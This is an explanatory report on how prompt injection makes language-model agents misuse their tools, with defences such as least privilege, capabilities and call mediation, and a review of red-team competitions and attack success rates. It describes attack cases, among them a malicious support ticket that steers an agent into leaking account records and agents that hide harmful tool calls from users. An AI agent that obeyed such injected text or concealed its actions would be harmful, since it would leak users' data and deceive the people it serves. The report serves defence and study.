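# Tool and function abuse by language-model agents: how prompts trigger API calls, and what least privilege and strict tool scopes can do

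## How a prompt becomes an action, and how this differs from attacking the endpoint

A language-model agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so the model's text can cause actions outside the conversation. A tool, also called a function, is an operation such as searching a mailbox, querying a database or writing a file. The model outputs a request for the operation, and ordinary software carries it out. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary. That one request in English triggers an email search, message retrieval and a write to local storage.

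An agent is useful because the user does not have to spell out the steps, which also makes it hard to secure. It acts with permissions that its operator, the organisation that deploys it, gave it in advance. Tool abuse means getting the agent to use one of its permitted tools for a purpose its user or operator did not intend. Putting text where the agent will read it can be enough, so the attacker need not break into anything or learn a password.

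Security engineers have much longer experience with direct endpoint misuse than with tool abuse through prompts. In direct misuse, an attacker sends hostile or unauthorised requests straight to a service's application programming interface (API), which takes requests from other programs at addresses called endpoints. Both kinds of attack can leak the same record or overwrite the same file. But their requests differ when they reach the service's checks, so a defence that stops one kind can fail to stop the other.

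### The tool-call loop

A company that sells software subscriptions might use an agent for customer support. The agent has four tools that let it read support tickets, look up customer accounts, send email and write files to a shared folder. Anyone can open a ticket through a form on the company's website. Each morning an employee asks the agent to read the new tickets, answer the simple ones and save a summary of the rest.

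The loop starts when the software around the model, which developers call the host or runtime, places a definition of each tool in the model's context, the text the model takes in before it produces its next output. Each definition consists of a name, a plain-language description and a list of arguments, which for the email tool would be a recipient, a subject and a body. The definitions let the model produce calls to software that its training never covered.

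Once the definitions and the staff member's request are in its context, the model writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The call has no effect in the outside world until the host reads it, finds the program behind the tool and runs it with those arguments. If the program has to reach another service, such as the accounts database, it attaches a stored credential, typically an API key or access token that the operator set up. The service checks the credential and performs the operation.

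The host then adds the result, such as the text of a ticket, an account record or an error message, to the context and runs the model again. The model writes either another call or a final answer. This loop may run dozens of times to handle a morning's tickets, and everything the agent has read so far can influence each new call.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, treats the moment of the call as the point where security succeeds or fails. It includes calls that read data as well as those that make payments or delete data, although the consequences differ. It argues that a model's choice of tool is only a proposal, and that another component has to decide whether to authorise the call. According to the review, many systems lack such a component. The operator states broad intentions ("ask before sending"),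 but no software intercepts each call and compares it with the task.

Developers can write the connection between an agent and its tools by hand, or they can use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. Under MCP, the host connects to a separate program, the MCP server, and requests a list of its tools. The host places their names, descriptions and argument formats in the model's context. When the model writes a call, the host forwards it to the server, which executes it and returns the result. The server may run on the user's own machine or belong to another company, in which case an outsider writes some of the text that steers the agent. Surapani and colleagues note that an outside server can change its tool descriptions later, which widens what the agent can do without any change to the operator's code.

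### Why instructions and data arrive as one stream

By the time the support agent opens its third ticket, the context holds the operator's standing instructions, four tool definitions, the staff member's request, two earlier tickets with their account records, and the new ticket. The model processes these as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Hosts mark where each part begins and who supplied it, but the marks are part of the same sequence. Developers train models to give the operator's and the user's words priority over text in a tool result, but this priority is a learned tendency. No separate mechanism stops a sentence in a ticket from affecting the next output just as a sentence in the request would.

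Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, call this failure to separate directives from content "instruction boundary collapse". SQL injection is a similar problem, in which text that a visitor types into a web form becomes part of a database command. Programs can reliably prevent it by sending the command and the visitor's values to the database separately, so that the database never runs the values as commands. Current language models have no equally reliable separation, because directives and content both reach the model through its context.

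Prompt injection exploits this. In direct prompt injection, the person using the agent types the hostile instructions. If the company let customers chat with the support agent, for example, a customer might try to get it to reveal someone else's account. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a tool's reply. With the support agent, the attacker could simply submit a ticket through the public form. The victim is then usually the person who started the agent, who may never see the text that redirected it.

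An agent that ignored every instruction it found in data would be severely limited, according to Christodorescu and colleagues. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise an issue on GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent finds that the issue depends on another one and summarises both. The user didn't ask for the second summary, but it makes the answer better. Agents also have to adjust their behaviour to tool documentation. The support agent faces the same ambiguity when a customer writes "please reply to my work address instead", because the instruction comes from a stranger but may well be reasonable. In the researchers' view, whether the result is a helpful adjustment or a harmful injection depends on where the triggering text came from and how far it changes the task.

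Neither is easy for software to establish. The same researchers compare agents with web browsers, which also load instructions from strangers, in the form of scripts. A browser records the address each script came from and confines the script to a restricted area with limited access to the rest of the page. An agent's context has no such dependable record of origin, and training a model to rank its instructions gives only probabilistic confinement. In their illustration, if a check refuses correctly 99 per cent of the time, an attacker can still look for the 1 per cent of cases it misses.

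### From a ticket to an action

Suppose someone opens a ticket that contains an ordinary complaint and also directions meant for the agent. The host fetches the ticket because the staff member asked for it, and the directions enter the context along with the complaint. The model may ignore them, and because its output is partly random, the same text can succeed on one run and fail on the next. If the model treats the directions as part of its task, its next tool call serves the attacker, and the damage depends on which tools the model can call.

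The text leads the agent to make an API call through the account tool and look up a customer who has nothing to do with the ticket. The lookup alone may do little harm, since the record goes only into the context, but any later call can now use it. The agent also uses the file tool to write text of the attacker's choosing to the shared folder. The harm comes later, when a colleague or another program opens the file and trusts it because it came from an internal system. The email tool sends a network request outside the company, and the message can include the account record. Removing the email tool would not necessarily stop data from leaving. If the agent's software fetches web pages or displays images from outside servers, the address it requests can itself contain data.

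Surapani and colleagues describe data theft through an agent as a combination of permission to read data and a tool that can send it out. An agent that can read accounts cannot leak them to a stranger if it has no way to send anything out. Similarly, an agent that can send email has little to leak if it reads no private data.

This kind of attack has worked against a real product. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a case in which a ticket in Jira, a system for tracking software tasks, led the AI code editor Cursor to leak secrets from a code repository, as well as personal files from the developer's machine, such as cloud-service credentials. The attack required the developer to have turned off confirmation for the tools involved. It also got past the model's refusal training through simple changes of wording.

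### The confused deputy

Programs had this kind of trouble long before language models. Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its engineers had installed a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The engineers also had the compiler record statistics about which language features people used, in a file in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in SYSX.

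The company also kept its billing information in SYSX. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had its licence, and the billing information was lost.

The compiler had permission to write to that file, but the user did not. Nobody forged a credential, and the operating system's check worked as designed. Hardy argues that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and the licence from the engineers, and could not specify which to use for each file. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone tricks into using that authority on behalf of a person who lacks it.

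Security researchers call the underlying condition ambient authority. A program has ambient authority when it only has to name an object and an operation, and the system decides whether to allow the request by checking which program made it, regardless of who prompted it. The support agent works this way if its account tool accepts any customer number and its email tool accepts any address. Each tool's credential belongs to the agent as a whole, so a call prompted by a stranger's ticket carries the same credential as one prompted by the staff member.

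Hardy objects to each of the obvious fixes, and his objections apply fairly well to agents. The compiler could refuse file names in SYSX, but that directory did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some users had good reason to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The rules for opening a file grew until Hardy needed fourteen "ands" and "ors" to write them down. An operator who keeps adding warnings to an agent's standing instructions has the same problem, and the model may not follow the warnings. Tymshare next added a way for a program to declare which of its two authorities it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two.

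Hardy's preferred solution is the capability. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defines a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access the object it names. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name. A user with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability for it to give, so the attack could not begin.

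For the support agent, a comparable design would replace the free choice of recipient with a reply handle that works only for the customer who opened the ticket. The account lookup needs the same restriction, because an attacker who opened the ticket could otherwise have the agent look up another customer and receive the record in the reply. Surapani and colleagues argue more generally that a capability for "the email API" still grants too much. They regard the approach as different in kind from blocking bad calls, because it removes the loose authority that an attacker would use. They found no agent framework in their review that enforced it from end to end.

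Agents complicate the compiler's problem in three ways. The compiler would have made the same mistake every time, whereas an agent's choices depend on the wording of its context and on chance. An agent also receives authority from more sources: the user, the operator, the host, and sometimes other agents that pass on parts of a task. Finally, the Tymshare user had to enter a file name where the compiler expected one, but someone attacking an agent can write ordinary prose in a document and rely on the model to turn it into arguments for a tool call.

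### Least privilege and complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protection in 1975, and two of them recur in nearly every proposal for securing agents. One of them, least privilege, requires that every program and every user operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Its main purpose, they write, is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the number of programs that need an audit when someone misuses a privilege. A program that follows the principle can still be tricked, but it can do less when that happens.

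Complete mediation is the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". It has two corollaries that are important for agents. The system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, and designers should be sceptical of proposals to save time by reusing the result of an earlier check.

Both principles depend on facts that an agent's design tends to obscure. To apply least privilege, someone has to know what the task is. The developer of a phone app knows this and can choose a fixed set of permissions before anyone installs it. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast this with an agent that a user tells to comment on GitLab issue 745 and then, a moment later, to summarise it. The first request requires write access to one comment box and nothing else on the site, while the second requires no write access. The minimum permissions have changed within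 one conversation, and the software has to infer the new ones from an English sentence while untrusted text from the issue page is in its context.

Surapani and colleagues apply least privilege at several levels. For the support agent, an operator could limit which tools the model has definitions for, which tools each step may use, which recipients and customer numbers a call may contain, and how much of an account record enters the context. If the agent hands part of its work to another agent, the second agent should receive only what that part requires. Removing the email tool is the crudest of these limits, and an operator whose agent has to answer customers will need the finer ones.

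Complete mediation is hard to apply here because the "source" of a request is ambiguous. The accounts service can check every request the support agent makes and identify the agent correctly each time, which in one sense satisfies the rule. But the request may have originated in a stranger's ticket, and the service can't detect that by checking the agent's identity. Surapani and colleagues therefore separate two records that a sound decision would need. One shows who delegated authority to whom, from the staff member through the operator to the agent. The other shows where each piece of content came from. A ticketing system belongs in both because the agent needs permission to read it and it is also a source of untrusted text.

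### Comparison with direct endpoint misuse

The differences are easiest to follow with one endpoint, say the company's accounts service, and two attackers, one who contacts it directly and one who writes a ticket.

| | Direct endpoint misuse | Tool abuse through an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who sends the request | The attacker, or a program under the attacker's control | The operator's own software, after the model writes a tool call |
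| Whose credential it carries | None, the attacker's own, or one the attacker stole | A valid credential that the operator or user gave the agent |
| What the endpoint's access check can examine | A caller who lacks the right to the operation, unless the credential is stolen or the check has a flaw | A known caller, a permitted operation and well-formed arguments |
| What the log shows | Often an unfamiliar caller, failed attempts or malformed input | A normal call by the agent; the ticket behind it appears only if the host keeps that record |
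| Which fix applies | Authentication, correct access rules, input validation, software patches, replacement of stolen keys | Fewer tools, narrower arguments and destinations, checks that consider the task and the origin of the text, approval for high-impact actions |

The right-hand column shows how every control at the endpoint can work and the harm still occur. Authentication establishes who is calling, and the caller really is the support agent. Input validation rejects malformed or dangerous values, but a real customer number and a properly formed email address are both valid. Rate limits stop floods of requests, but a single email can carry a confidential record. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a list of risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), includes rate limiting among the measures that can reduce the damage but will not prevent it. Rate limiting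 slows the losses, so somebody may notice before they mount up.

Splitting the work between services makes detection even harder. The accounts service receives a lookup and the mail service receives a message, but neither has data showing that the lookup's results went into the message. Surapani and colleagues use a similar pair, reading a sensitive file and then sending an email, to argue that checks must cover the sequence of calls as well as each individual call.

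They also trace a longer, hypothetical path through several agents. A user authorises an agent to summarise invoices in an inbox. One message contains text asking for a side effect, such as forwarding data or making a payment. The agent passes this request to a second agent that handles finance, but the read-only limit is lost in the handover. The payment tool then receives a valid credential and executes the request. The service can confirm who the caller is, but it cannot determine that text in an email caused the agent to exceed what the user had delegated.

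Better credentials offer limited protection against tool abuse. An ordinary API key works for anyone who has it. Tokens under OAuth, a common standard for granting one program limited access to another, can restrict an agent to sending mail, but this permission does not normally specify the task, the recipient or the content. Other schemes make a stolen token less useful by requiring the caller to prove that it holds a secret key, or by confirming which software is running. In tool abuse, these checks succeed because the correct software is running with its own key.

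An often recommended measure is to give the agent only the permissions of the person it is serving. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, Google's guidance for phone app developers, recommends this rather than a broad account for the whole application, and adds that the services behind the app should check every request themselves. This clearly helps against direct prompt injection, because a customer chatting with the support agent could reach only their own record, however persuasive the message. It helps less when the agent works for a staff member who may open any account, because an indirect injection then acts with that person's permissions, and the ticket attack can be carried out entirely within them.

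The accounts service, as the endpoint, can refuse a mismatched lookup if it requires evidence of the current ticket and its author with each call. Surapani and colleagues compare six places where software could allow or refuse a call, from a guard beside the model to the final service. Checks close to the model have access to more of the task and its history but are easier to bypass, while the service provides a strong boundary but usually lacks the information about why the call was made. They recommend checks in several places, which is sensible but leaves the operator to pass the missing information from one check to the next.

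### Where the two routes overlap

The separation breaks down when a tool or the software around it has an ordinary flaw. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on the chatbot DeepSeek in which an uploaded text file containing a prompt injection led the model to produce a script. The victim's browser ran the script, which sent the attacker the token that kept the victim logged in. The browser ran it because of a cross-site scripting flaw, a web weakness that programmers have known about for decades and can repair without changing the model. In another of their cases, model output contained control codes that a user's terminal program acted on. Filtering those codes out of the output would also be a conventional repair.

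Such flaws can make an agent a route to software that an outsider could not otherwise reach. A reporting service inside the company's network might mishandle certain inputs for years without consequence, because only employees can contact it. Once an agent that reads public tickets can call the service, strangers have some influence over its inputs. Input validation is the right defence here, although it did nothing against a well-formed email to the wrong person. An operator has to treat the arguments a model writes as untrusted, because they may exploit a software flaw or make a valid request for the wrong action.

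Tool abuse differs from direct endpoint misuse with stolen credentials. A thief who has copied the support agent's API key can contact the accounts service from anywhere, without involving a model, until the key is replaced. Replacing the key doesn't stop tool abuse, because the key never left the company and the operator will give the new one to the same agent. Tool abuse can lead to direct misuse, however, when an agent can read files that contain secrets. Christodorescu and colleagues include a case in which injected text led Devin, an AI agent for programming, to send out secrets from its working environment, which the attacker could then use for direct misuse.

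### Tool misuse and excessive agency

OWASP, whose vocabulary is now common in this field, defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that lets a system take damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output. That output may result from a prompt injection, a badly written prompt or a weak model. Excessive agency is a property of the system's design, so an agent can have it for years without incident.

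OWASP traces excessive agency to excessive functionality, excessive permissions or excessive autonomy, often in combination. The support agent would have excessive functionality if its ticket tool could also delete tickets and nobody needed it to. It would have excessive permissions if its account tool only read records but connected to the database with an identity that could also change them. It would have excessive autonomy if it carried out high-impact actions with no independent check or approval.

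OWASP (2025) gives tool misuse its own entry in a separate list of risks for agents, released in December 2025. According to TechRepublic's summary, *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, the entry covers agents that misuse legitimate tools because of ambiguous prompts, excess privilege or poisoned inputs. This is broader than tool abuse, in which an attacker gets the agent to act. An agent that deletes the wrong folder after a vague request has misused a tool even though no attacker was involved. The list treats identity and privilege abuse, in which agents reuse, escalate or leak inherited credentials and access, as another risk.

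Excessive agency makes tool misuse more damaging, but either can occur without the other. A support agent that can only reply to a ticket's author has little excess agency, yet an attacker might still induce it to falsely promise that author a refund. In August, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list of top security risks for language-model applications. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, excessive agency rose from sixth in the 2025 edition to third, and prompt injection remains first.

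OWASP illustrates the causes and their remedies with a personal assistant that has access to a mailbox so that it can summarise incoming messages. The extension its developer chose can also send mail. A malicious email causes the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The developer could have used an extension that only reads mail, connected to the mail service with read-only permission, or required the user to review each draft and press "send". Either of the first two would prevent the assistant from sending the information by email, even if the model followed the attacker's text exactly. User review leaves sending possible and depends on the user noticing what is wrong with the draft.

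## Red-team tests of how often prompts make agents misuse tools

In a red-team test, people or programs attack a system with its owner's consent to learn what a real attacker could do. Tests of agents usually report an attack success rate, which is either the share of attempts in which the agent does the harmful act or the share of scenarios in which it does so within a stated number of attempts. These tests try to measure how often a model obeys hostile text it reads, which the support-agent example left open. The best models of late 2026 obey far less often than the best of early 2025. But the rate varies so much with the attacker's skill, knowledge and patience that a percentage means little without the details of the test.

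### Early benchmarks and the design of AgentDojo

The first benchmarks were small and touched no live services. ToolEmu (Ruan et al., 2023) used a language model to simulate tools, so that risky operations could be tested without building the tools themselves. It mostly tested whether agents do damage with no attacker present. InjecAgent (Zhan et al., 2024) added an attacker. It put hostile instructions into a tool's reply and recorded whether the agent then called the tool the attacker wanted. An agent built on GPT-4 did so in 24 per cent of 1,054 cases.

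Researchers still use AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, to score defences, including tool restrictions and systems that track where data came from. It simulates four settings: an office with email, a calendar and files; a Slack workspace; a travel agency; and a bank. The original version has 97 ordinary user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to a stranger. Pairing each user task with every attacker goal from the same setting gives 629 test cases.

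In each case, the user's request leads the agent to read data that contains the attack. The agent then works with tools that change the simulated mailbox or bank account. When it stops, ordinary code inspects the result to see whether the bill was paid and whether money went to the attacker, so no model has to judge whether the agent's answer sounds compromised.

AgentDojo measures how many user tasks the agent completes with no attack, how many it completes under attack, and how often the attacker's goal succeeds. Without the first two scores, a defence that refused every tool call would look perfect. The benchmark's weak point is that many researchers run only the attack texts supplied with it, though they can write their own, and anyone who builds a defence can study the supplied texts in advance.

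### The 2025 competition

A public contest avoids that problem, because participants invent new attacks and drop the ones that fail. The security firm Gray Swan held one from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the sponsors. Zou and colleagues (2025) report in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* that almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attempts on agents built on 22 models. In each of the 44 scenarios, the agent had simulated tools and a policy to follow, and the participant tried to cause a specific violation. In one example, a person chatting with a medical assistant got it to fetch and disclose another patient's records. Automated judges scored the attempts, and government experts ruled on appeals.

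More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model repeatedly committed every type of violation. Indirect injection, through data that the agent read, succeeded in 27.1 per cent of sessions, against 5.7 per cent for direct injection through chat. For forbidden actions carried out with tools, the category closest to tool abuse, the rates were 36.8 and 4.2 per cent. Participants chose their own methods, so differences between the people who used each method may explain some of the gap. The gap is still large, and operators are least likely to watch the indirect route.

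Zou and colleagues then ran 4,700 of the strongest attacks on 19 models, some of which had not been in the contest. With one attack per scenario, agents broke policy in 20 to 60 per cent of the scenarios. With ten, most models came close to 100 per cent. Every attack in this set had already succeeded at least once, so these figures apply to an attacker who already has a collection of working attacks. More capable models were not reliably safer. Two OpenAI models of similar ability, o3-mini and o4-mini, differed substantially in how often attacks succeeded.

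### The 2026 competition and the concealment rule

Gray Swan's next contest required most attacks to stay hidden, because an agent that mentions a harmful act gives the user a chance to react. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes 41 scenarios, of which 18 involved ordinary tools, 15 involved programming and 8 had the agent operate a screen with mouse and keyboard. The participant controlled one fixed piece of outside data, such as an email or a code comment. The harmful act was always closely related to the agent's current task. For instance, an agent sorting email might mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

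A program checked whether the agent had made the harmful tool call. A second judge then rated whether the agent's final answer concealed both the injection and the tool call, and sometimes whether it misled the user about what had happened. Of the 41 scenarios, 34 used both checks and seven used only the first.

The 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded (roughly 3.2 per cent). Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found a successful attack on Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and on Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. Attacks succeeded most often in ordinary tool use, at 4.8 per cent, followed by screen use at 3.1 per cent and programming at 2.5 per cent.

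The headline rates are too low as a measure of tool abuse because they count a harmful action only if the attempt also passed the check on the final answer. A payment or a leaked file does the same harm even if the agent reports it afterwards. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 16 per cent of attempts produced the harmful action, nearly twice the reported 8.5 per cent, and about 53 per cent of these passed the check. On Opus 4.5, the harmful action occurred in roughly 2 per cent of attempts, and only about 24 per cent of these passed.

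Other features of the contest push the rates up. Participants saw the whole conversation before writing the attack and knew the exact tool call they had to produce, whereas a stranger who files a support ticket knows neither. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn. The bound applies to the attacks people found in a few weeks and excludes attackers who work on an agent over several turns.

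### How attacks carry over between models

After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 contest models and two others. The 44 attacks in this set that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on every other model. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never succeeded on Opus 4.5 and succeeded only 1 per cent of the time on the related Sonnet 4.5. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

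The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped analyse the data, stresses the same asymmetry in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. CAISI suggests that the universal attacks may exploit weaknesses that models share in how they follow instructions. If so, an operator gains little by having another company's model check the first, since the same text may get past both. An operator who moves an agent to a less robust model to save money also exposes it to attacks developed against more robust ones.

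A successful attack did not always work again when rerun on the same model. Even against the Claude and GPT models, which did comparatively well here, attacks worked again in at least half of the reruns. A single failed rerun is therefore weak evidence that a developer has fixed the problem.

### Results for the models of 2026

Most of the models in that contest are now several generations old. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (a developer's report on a model's tests and risks) has the broadest comparison of newer ones. The comparison uses a newer Gray Swan benchmark with 28 scenarios, in which the attacker tries to leak private data, destroy data, compromise a system or trigger an unwanted payment. The 1,130 attacks come from another round of red-teaming and had carried over well between models.

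A single attempt succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2 per cent of cases, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0 per cent. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1 and 20.0 per cent. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 16.5 per cent of cases against Muse Spark, the most robust model from any company other than Anthropic, and in 43.9 per cent against GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller GPT-5.6 model. Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards and reached the others through public services that may have had some. This difference favours the competitors if anything, but the results are still Anthropic's account of its own product.

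Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every reported prompt-injection test, but it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) locates the weakness in text that users paste in themselves. This is plausible, because an employee who copies a ticket into the chat, perhaps as a precaution, moves a stranger's words into the part of the context whose instructions the model is more likely to follow.

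In *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, Cross (2026) reports OpenAI's figures of 7 October 2026 for GPT-6 Sol. The model scored 99.99 per cent against direct injection and 97.13 per cent against indirect injection, which is 0.01 and 2.87 per cent short of a perfect score. The gap between the two routes seen in the 2025 contest therefore persists. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in the previous generation. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

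Small models are improving too, which matters because operators often choose them for high-volume work such as sorting tickets. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, the budget model in question, is much better at this than its predecessor.

### The effect of repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can usually try again, since sending another email costs nothing. If every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, and no attempt affects another, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For Opus 5, p is 0.002, so the chance after 15 attempts would be 1 − 0.998^15, or about 3.0 per cent. The same sum for GPT-5.6 Sol gives about 38 per cent. Anthropic's measured figures are lower:

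| Model | One attempt | Within 15, if attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed | Within 15, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 38% | 20.0% |

The formula overshoots because some scenarios are easy to attack and others nearly impossible, and a one-attempt rate averages over both. Extra attempts rarely succeed in the nearly impossible scenarios, and they add little in an easy one after the first success. Similar attacks also tend to fail together, so a variation on a failed attack is less likely to succeed than an independent attempt.

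Another test in the Opus 5 card shows extreme clustering. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios where the agent operated a screen. With the model's extended reasoning switched on, 0.54 per cent of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, or about 15, all in a single scenario. The formula would have predicted at least one success in about two-thirds of the scenarios. The success rate in that single scenario was about 7.5 per cent per attempt, enough to make a success more likely than not within ten independent attempts. The average therefore understates the risk for an operator whose agent resembles that scenario.

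The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single very strong attack from a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against that model 4.7 per cent of the time, rising to 33.6 per cent within ten attempts and 63 per cent within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38 per cent within ten and 99 per cent within 100, so the gap between the reported and expected rates widens with more attempts.

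The formula assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failure, so the actual chance of success may be higher than the formula predicts. In the 2026 contest, the number of successes against each model rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts, so participants were not running out of ideas.

An attacker can also target many victims with one text on a public web page. If 10,000 agents read it and it works 0.2 per cent of the time, the attacker can expect an average of about 20 successes, whether or not they cluster. The 0.2 per cent comes from attacks that Gray Swan's partners selected for strength, so an ordinary attacker would probably do worse.

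### Why rates from different tests do not compare

Claude Opus 4.5 has been through enough tests to show how much the results depend on the test. In one browser test, Anthropic used an automated attacker that combines techniques already known to work.

| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 competition (Dziemian and colleagues) | All attempts by participants, including poor ones; most had to stay hidden from the user | 0.5% |
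| Rerun after the competition (Dziemian and colleagues) | Attacks that had already succeeded on at least one model | 2.5% |
| Gray Swan benchmark (The Decoder) | One very strong attack | 4.7% |
| Gray Swan benchmark (The Decoder) | At least one success within 100 attempts | 63% |
| Browser test (Anthropic) | Attempts by the automated attacker, model alone | 8.0% |
| Browser test (Anthropic) | The same attacker, with improved safeguards around the model | 1.4% |

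These numbers are all correct, but they measure different things, so a company advertising the model or a rival criticising it could choose one that suits its purpose. The choice of denominator alone can change a rate considerably. In the 2025 contest, 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, a rate of 3.4 per cent, whereas Zou and colleagues divide by user sessions and report an average of 12.7 per cent.

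The gap between two models can also vary from test to test. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.6 per cent of the time against Claude Mythos 5 and 2.0 per cent against Opus 5. In Anthropic's browser test, with extended reasoning and no safeguards, the rates were 29.7 and 3.7 per cent respectively. An operator choosing between the two models for browsing would have learned little from the Gray Swan results.

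### Attackers who adapt

Models score highest on fixed lists of known attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for the August versions, reports a perfect score of 1.000 for GPT-5.6 Sol against known injections in connectors, the links between ChatGPT and outside services. An older model, GPT-5.5 Instant, had already scored 1.000 on the same test. A test that models already pass perfectly can detect if a later model does worse, but it can't show how a model would handle attacks that aren't on the list.

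In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) retested published defences against attackers who adapted their methods to each one, and most of the defences failed. Dziemian and colleagues cite the paper for its finding that adaptive attacks easily got past defences with reported attack success rates of 0 per cent. Anthropic also cites it when warning that fixed datasets "can provide a false sense of security".

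Human red-teamers adapt, but they may still miss most vulnerabilities. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models, rewarding it whenever an injection worked and rewarding the defending models when they resisted and finished their original tasks. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports a test of the model against GPT-5.1 in a copy of the competition's scenarios. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84 per cent of those scenarios, while people had found one in 13 per cent.

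Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 include attackers of this kind. In the programming test, Gray Swan's automated attacker had 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. It succeeded in 0.56 per cent of attempts, spread over 13 scenarios. It had developed its attacks against earlier models before Anthropic transferred it to Opus 5, so an attacker who practised on Opus 5 itself might do better.

### Training as a solution

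The main reason for optimism is how quickly models have improved. With extended reasoning on, the attack success rate fell from 7.03 per cent for Opus 4.8 to 0.56 per cent for Opus 5 in the programming test, and from 31.5 to 3.7 per cent in the browser test. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and reports that Sol then failed on only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct injections. One class of attack, which imitates a model's own reasoning, reached success rates above 95 per cent on GPT-5.1 but works less than 10 per cent of the time on Sol. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary ability, so the improvement did not come merely from refusing more. Anthropic has retired the benchmark that came out of the 2025 contest because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases.

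GPT-5.6 improved less on an outside test than on OpenAI's own. OpenAI counted six times fewer failures on its hardest direct-injection benchmark than its best model had shown four months earlier. On the Gray Swan benchmark of indirect injections, Sol scored 20.0 per cent within 15 attempts, and its predecessor GPT-5.5 scored 20.8. Training may have helped mostly with direct attacks, or mostly with attacks that resemble GPT-Red's. Either way, the improvement did not carry over to indirect injections, which matter most for an agent reading other people's text.

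The best result also owes much to software outside the model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on a browser test in which no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. Opus 5 was running with Anthropic's auto mode, which scans incoming data for injected instructions and separately blocks tool calls that look dangerous. Without auto mode, attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios against Opus 5 and 71 against Mythos 5. With it, none succeeded against Mythos 5 either. At the 95 per cent confidence level, no failures in 129 scenarios is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3 per cent in similar scenarios, and new attacks could raise that rate.

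Schneier (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that prompt injection cannot be prevented in general, but that blocking it in specific cases is getting much better. A reader objected under the post that the impossibility has not been proved, and that a different architecture might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. The objection is fair for future models, but today's agents still take in both as one stream. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, as The Decoder notes. The security company PromptArmor, which has a commercial interest in the matter, claims in *FrontierBreach* that it successfully attacked leading models from every provider during long business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio.

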